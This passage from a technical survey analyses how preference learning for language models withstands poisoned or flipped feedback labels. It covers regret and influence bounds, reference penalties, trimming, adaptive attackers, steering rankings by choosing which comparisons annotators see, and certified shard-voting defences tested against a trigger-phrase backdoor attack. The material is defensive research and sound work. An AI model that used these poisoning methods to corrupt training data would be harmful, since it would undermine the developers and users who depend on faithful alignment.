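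Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give a bound for an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner receives one label per round and knows an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. Its goal is the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With linear rewards and known dynamics, the leading terms in the regret are

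$$\frac{d}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}} \;+\; \frac{dK}{\gamma\alpha}.$$

The first term accounts for noise in honest answers, and the second accounts for the flips. With $T = 10{,}000$, $K = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$ (the ordinary average), both terms equal $100d/\gamma$. If only the worst 10% of outcomes count, the first term rises to $316d/\gamma$ and the second to $1{,}000d/\gamma$. The flip term grows more because an attacker can concentrate flips on the outcomes that determine the objective. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than an otherwise similar unweighted method that also allowed for flips.

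### Why more data may not remove the error

If the number of false labels is fixed, their share of the data shrinks as honest labels accumulate, and their effect disappears. Ni and Lai's bound on the average regret per round then falls to zero. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the labels, so that $K = \epsilon T$, the bound contains a term $d\epsilon/(\gamma\alpha)$ that does not shrink with more data.

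No method can avoid an error of this kind, because different true rewards can produce the same data. In the example with one gap, a win rate of 70% could come from a true gap of 2.20 under attack or from a true gap of 0.85 without one. Any estimate is at least 0.67 away from the true gap in one of the two cases, however large the dataset.

### Trusting the data, a reference or both

The next table compares the two approaches. It assumes an averaged loss with a fixed $\lambda$ for the reference method.

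| | Penalty toward a reference | Recovery from mostly honest data |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer trusts | The reference reward | An honest majority, the preference model and the coverage |
| What the theorem limits | Movement away from the clean estimate | Distance from the true reward, or loss in true reward |
| More data, fixed number of false labels | Movement vanishes, but fidelity error remains | Error vanishes |
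| More data, fixed share of false labels | Movement stays below $\epsilon B/\lambda$ | Error can remain, of order $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the better cases |
| Most labels hostile | Estimate stays within $B/\lambda$ of the reference | No useful guarantee, and the ranking may reverse |

The hard limit described earlier, which keeps the weights within a distance $R$ of the reference, already combines protection from the data and the reference. For feature differences of length at most 1, its bound on the error from false labels becomes the smaller of $\epsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ and $2R$, provided that the true weights also lie within $R$ of the reference. For example, if $R = 1$, $1/\gamma = 9.5$ and coverage is the best possible, the reference limits the error to 2. With ten features and 0.1% of labels flipped, the data give a tighter limit of 0.095. With 384 features and 1% flipped, the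 limit from the data is 37, so only the reference's limit matters.

Corrections also work together with a penalty toward a reference. Since they keep the slope of each comparison's loss below $\lambda_c$, one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\lambda_c B/n$ when $\lambda_c$ is below one half. The influence bound becomes

$$\frac{2\lambda_c\,\epsilon B}{\lambda},$$

which at $\lambda_c = 0.1$ is a fifth of the original. In the example with one gap, a reference of 2, $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 0.3$ give an estimate of 2.07 on clean data, 1.99 after 20 reversals and 1.83 after 60. But the corrections weaken honest labels too. With a reference of −2, the estimate from clean data is −1.74, compared with −1.31 without corrections, so honest evidence has even less power to overcome a bad reference.

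## The other assumptions: simple models, a known budget, a fixed attack

Most of the guarantees so far also assume that the reward is linear in fixed features, that the defender knows an upper limit on the number of false labels, and that the attacker finishes before training starts. The guarantees that bound the distance from people's true preferences also assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Any of these assumptions can fail in real systems.

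### When the reward is a neural network

Both halves of the proof of the influence bound depend on a linear reward. In a neural network, a flip no longer shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, and the data loss can curve downward. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ offsets the downward curvature only where that curvature is weaker than $\lambda$.

The bound can fail for a network with only two weights. Suppose that the reward gap is $w_1w_2$ on a main topic and $w_1$ on a minor topic. Suppose also that the reference is zero, $\lambda = 0.1$, and 80% of the labels on the main topic favour the better response. Setting both weights to about 0.9 or both to about −0.9 fits the main topic equally well, because the product is the same. The labels on the minor topic therefore determine which solution fits better overall. If 1,001 of the 100,000 comparisons are on the minor topic and their labels split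 501 to 500, flipping one label can reverse the majority and move the gap on that topic from about 0.9 to about −0.9. In a linear model with feature differences of length 1, one flip could move the weights by at most 0.0001.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported preliminary tests of their defences on a small network with eight hidden units, which scored responses using 32 fixed features. They trained it on 6,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, choosing flips that would steer training toward a policy learned from fully reversed labels. The table shows the average divergence from the policy that undefended DPO learns from clean data.

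| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Trimming | 0.297 | 0.115 |
| Soft trimming | 0.241 | 0.128 |

The pattern matches the log-linear experiments. The penalty helped, and trimming helped only when combined with it, but at a 5% budget every version with the penalty did worse than no defence.

The trimming rule ranks comparisons by how much a flip could shift the gradient, and in a network this ranking goes out of date. Recalculating it every 500 steps lowered the score for trimming with a penalty from 0.115 to 0.106. These results suggest that the methods can work outside the linear case, but the network has only 272 adjustable weights and fixed features, and no theorem supports the results.

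### When a win lowers the winner's score

A model that generalises can lower an option's score after someone prefers that option. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with a linear model of two features. Option $a$ has features $(1,0)$ and option $b$ has $(2,0)$. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$, training lowers the weight on the first feature, because $b$ has more of it. But $a$'s score equals that weight, so it falls too.

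For example, with a reference of $(1, 0.6)$ and $\lambda = 1$, a single win for $a$ over $b$ lowers $a$'s score from 1 to 0.40 and $b$'s from 2 to 0.80. A third option with features $(0,1)$ stays at 0.6, so it now ranks above $a$.

The influence bound still holds here, because it limits the size of a movement in any direction. But a defender cannot always tell from the labels which response an attacker wants to promote. Fageot and colleagues point out that honest annotators are affected too, since people whose sincere answers hurt the option they prefer may want to withdraw those answers or start answering tactically.

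The same thing happens with language models. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that training on a preference for one response over another can lower the preferred response's probability and reward. They proved that DPO and related methods still have a weaker property called local pairwise monotonicity, which means that giving a comparison slightly more weight raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The scores may both fall, as in the example, as long as the loser's falls further.

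Fageot and colleagues rule the problem out with a condition on the features. Let $X$ be the table of inner products between the options' feature vectors. For every $c > 0$, the inverse of $X + cI$ must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. The example fails this condition because $b$'s row has a negative sum whenever $c < 1$. They liken a model that meets the condition to heat flow. Each comparison pumps heat from the loser to the winner, and some of it leaks to similar options, but the winner never ends up colder.

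One design that meets the condition gives each video its own score plus a score shared by its channel. Random features often fail the condition when there are many more options than features. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, so its features are unlikely to meet the condition by chance.

### What a bounded training region hides

Yang and colleagues also prove bounds for trimming without a penalty. The curvature must then come from the data loss, which flattens as reward gaps grow, so these bounds assume that training stays within a distance $R$ of the reference.

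Under this assumption, the theorem divides by a constant that contains a very small number, the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward gap. With $\beta = 1$ and feature differences of length 1, that gap is $R$ and the slope there is about $e^{-R}$. In the paper's main experiment, the clean solution was about 20 from the reference, so $R$ must be at least 20 and the slope could be as low as two in a billion.

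Adding the penalty helps, but not enough for these settings. If 30% of the labels are false, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $R = 20$, the bound for the penalty alone is about 320, but the assumption already implies the two runs can't end more than $2R = 40$ apart. The theorem gives a tighter bound than 40 only if the attacker flips fewer than about 2% of the labels.

Without the assumption or a penalty, the damage may have no limit. Yang and colleagues prove this with a completely flat loss. An attack that adds a constant slope to this loss moves the weights by the same amount at every step, indefinitely. The influence bound doesn't need a bounded region, because the penalty supplies the curvature.

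### Guessing the budget

An error in $K$, the assumed number of false labels, has little effect on the penalty. If the attacker flips twice as many labels as the designer expected, the influence bound doubles. Trimming depends more directly on $K$ because it removes exactly $K$ comparisons, and its guarantee as stated covers only attacks with at most $K$ flips.

Yang and colleagues tested wrong guesses about the share of flipped labels on three datasets of 6,000 training pairs. The attacker always flipped 20%, while the defender assumed between zero and 32%. The table compares results at the two ends of that range, again measured by divergence from the clean policy.

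| Dataset | No defence | Penalty only | Trimming 32% only | Trimming 32% and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.029 |

Every version with the penalty beat the undefended policy at every assumed budget. This is weak evidence that trimming works when the assumed budget is wrong, since the penalty alone, which does not use $K$, provides nearly all of the improvement. Trimming without a penalty mostly did worse as the assumed budget rose, even when the higher value was closer to the true budget.

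They also chose $K$ by comparing each result with the clean policy on held-out prompts, which a real defender could not do. Only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets reached the true 20%. So the value of $K$ that works best in practice is often too low for the theorem to apply.

### Attackers who respond to training

Yang and colleagues' guarantees assume that the set of flipped labels stays fixed while the model trains. But when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback, attackers can watch the model change and adjust their answers.

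A short calculation extends the influence bound to one version of this problem. Suppose the learner takes one small gradient step per comparison, with learning rate $\eta$, and the attacker has probability $\epsilon$ of being allowed to flip each label. At every step, the penalty multiplies the distance between the attacked and clean weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and a flip adds at most $\eta B$. The average distance therefore never exceeds $\epsilon B/\lambda$, even if the attacker sees the current weights before each decision.

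The calculation requires the honest comparisons to be the same with and without the attack. If annotators compare the current model's own answers, an attack also changes which honest comparisons are collected later, so there is no single clean dataset to measure against.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer a more general method. Each new record has probability $\epsilon$ of coming from an attacker who has seen everything so far. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm when the weights are $\theta$, let $z$ be the attacker's record, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the next update. For any function $h$, the long-run average harm is at most

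$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta')\big] + \ell(\theta) - h(\theta)\Big\}.$$

If $C$ is this maximum, the harm at each step is at most $C$ plus the expected fall in $h$ during that step. Over a long run, the rises and falls in $h$ cancel, so the average harm per step is at most $C$.

For example, suppose a learner tracks the average of a stream of numbers by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new one. Genuine numbers average zero, and the attacker wants the estimate as high as possible but can't send anything above 10. Choosing $h(\theta) = \theta/\eta$ gives $C = 10\epsilon$, or 0.5 when 5% of the numbers come from the attacker. An attacker who sends 10 every time reaches exactly this value, so in this case the attacker gains nothing by watching the learner.

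For harder problems, Bose and colleagues restrict $h$ to quadratic functions so that a computer can search for the one that gives the lowest bound. They apply this to estimating averages and to linear classifiers with a penalty on the weights. They also choose the learning rate and the penalty by minimising the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the bound across related datasets.

The reward-learning experiment uses HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward is linear in features from BERT, an early language model. Poorly chosen settings had high bounds, and simulated attacks confirmed that these settings were vulnerable. Settings chosen with the help of the bound were more robust. However, the model learned from ratings with a different loss from the Bradley-Terry one, so the certificate does not apply directly to a Bradley-Terry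 fit. The certificate also limits only the long-run average, so an attacker who needs the model to misbehave on one particular day could do more harm than the average suggests.

### When no set of scores fits people's choices

The influence bound doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, but the fidelity error does, because $\theta^*$ stands for weights that describe people's true preferences. If no such weights exist, the estimate needs another interpretation. With enough data and no penalty, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, and Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair of responses counts toward closeness in proportion to how often annotators compare it.

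These proportions can decide the ranking. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the three scores are equal. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A scores 1.13 points above B, and C scores halfway between them. A then wins, although 80% of people prefer C to A. If annotators compared B with C most often instead, B would win.

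Someone who controls which comparisons annotators see can choose the winner without falsifying any labels. A budget that limits only flipped labels does not restrict this attack. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, changing the mix of comparisons would affect only how precisely the data determine each reward gap.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for preference learning that hold when the model is wrong, with extra terms for the error that even the best available reward would make. When preferences form a cycle like this one, those terms can't be zero. Other methods handle cycles by predicting each choice directly, but they have no reward function and therefore no reference reward.

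### Following every possible training run

For a neural network, a defender can try to track all the models that an attack could produce. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues do this in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, they calculate limits on each record's gradient that hold for any weights still possible and any change the attacker could make. They then assume the worst $n$ changes in the batch and widen the limits on the weights accordingly. If every model within the final limits gives the same answer to a question, no permitted attack can change that answer.

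The method works with ordinary training and does not need a convex loss. Its weakness is that it assumes the worst case for each weight separately, although no single attack could push all the weights to their limits at once. These limits get looser in deeper and wider networks and with longer training. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on small networks for tasks such as predicting electricity use and steering a car, but not on language models. In one test, they retrained the final layer of a network that recognised abnormal retinal scans, using a mix of scans that included a new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the guarantee had to allow for false labels on about 600 of the 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch. On images of handwritten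 digits with flipped labels, the method never gave a better guarantee than splitting the data among thousands of separate models.

### Splitting the data and voting

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply that approach to language models. They divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models write an answer by voting on each token, which is a word or piece of a word. One poisoned record can affect only one shard, so it can change only one model's vote.

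Changing a vote can take one from the leading token and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the result is safe from $k$ poisoned records when

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1.$$

With 20 shards, even a unanimous vote is safe from at most nine manipulated records. The proof makes no assumption about the model, the loss or what the attacker writes in a record.

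This rule certifies stability, meaning that no token changes. Ghitu and Wicker also certify validity, meaning that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 12 models vote for one harmless token, eight vote for another and none votes for the harmful one. Two poisoned records might be enough to change which harmless token wins, but at least seven votes would have to move to the harmful token for it to tie for first place.

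Ghitu and Wicker trained OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B on the HH-RLHF preference data, using DPO and 20 shards for each. The table gives the average guaranteed length in tokens. The stability columns count the tokens at the start of an answer that no attack could change. For validity, they took an unsafe answer from the dataset and counted the tokens before the first one that an attacker could make the models produce, given the preceding text.

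| Poisoned records | Stability, OLMo | Stability, Gemma | Stability, Qwen | Validity, OLMo | Validity, Gemma | Validity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 21.8 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

With one poisoned record, the stability guarantee covers only about six tokens, and with nine it covers less than one on average. A second voting round between the two leading tokens raises these figures to about eight and one. HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 comparisons, so nine records are less than 0.01% of it.

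When one attack has to succeed across a batch of 100 prompts, Ghitu and Wicker report much longer validity guarantees, of at least 21 tokens with nine poisoned records. These figures are less certain than those in the table because the paper's optimisation problem doesn't match its proof. In the optimisation problem, an attacker can gain only from models that already vote for the target, but according to the proof, those are the models the attacker cannot exploit.

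More shards can protect against more manipulated records. In a test on choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples among 500 models, which learned from example answers instead of preferences. The typical answer was safe from changes to about 0.5% of the data. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

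The ensembles also resisted a practical attack far larger than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data with the trigger-phrase attack from PoisonBench. In the worst case, attack success fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble. Some of that drop may come from shorter training rather than from splitting the data, because each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

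Short training may also strengthen the certificates. All 20 models start from the same pretrained model, and the less each one learns from its shard, the more often they will agree. If they learned nothing, every vote would be unanimous and the preference data would have no effect. The pretrained model would then act much like a reference reward under a very strong penalty. The certificates do not cover an attacker who has tampered with the pretrained model.
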